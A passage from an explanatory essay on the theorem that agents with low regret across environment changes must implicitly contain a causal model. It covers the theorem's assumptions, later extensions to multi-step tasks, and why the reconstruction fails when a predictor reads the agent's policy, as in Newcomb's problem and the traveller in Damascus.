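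If the forecaster is allowed a regret of up to 0.05, it can switch anywhere between about 0.594 and 0.656, and the experimenter's estimate will be between 76% and 84%. When the regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies with low regret. They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables.

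The theorem does not imply that the agent consults anything like a diagram of causes. It implies that its policies contain the same information as one. The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret after every change in a large class, which includes forcing a variable to a value, altering its values by a fixed rule, and random mixtures of such changes.
- The agent knows which change has occurred. Coping with unknown changes is harder, so it requires at least as much knowledge.
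- Some change in the environment would change which policy is best.
- The agent's choice has no causal effect on the parts of the environment that determine its payoff.

Even then, the result covers only "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a cause may never affect expected utility.

The last assumption in the list excludes most tasks with several steps, where one act affects the situation the agent faces next. Later work relaxes it. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned to predict the effects of its acts. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan (2025) extend the original theorem to single decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

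None of these settings obviously includes a predictor. *General Agents Contain World Models* assumes that what happens next depends on the current state and act, whereas in the Newcomblike decision processes of Bell and colleagues it may also depend directly on the policy. If a predictor reads a program after the owner has chosen it, one could treat the choice of program as the decision and the forecast as one of its effects. Ceriscioli and Mohan consider tasks of this kind. But this treatment fails if the predictor made its forecast before the choice, because the choice then has no effect on the forecast.

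The reconstruction can fail in the case of the traveller in Damascus. An experimenter might offer to rewrite Death's appointment book with some probability, and vary that probability to see when the traveller changes her plans. If the book were fixed, this would reveal the chance that it names Aleppo. But if Death reads her policy, that chance is 1% while she plans to stay and 99% while she plans to flee, so the experimenter has no single probability to recover.

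We learn nothing from the theorem in Newcomb's problem, because the regret it uses holds the contents of the box fixed when the policy varies. Two-boxing is then the best policy whether the box is full, empty or filled at random. A program that always takes both boxes therefore has zero regret however we change the contents, and we can't infer anything from its choices about how the predictor works.
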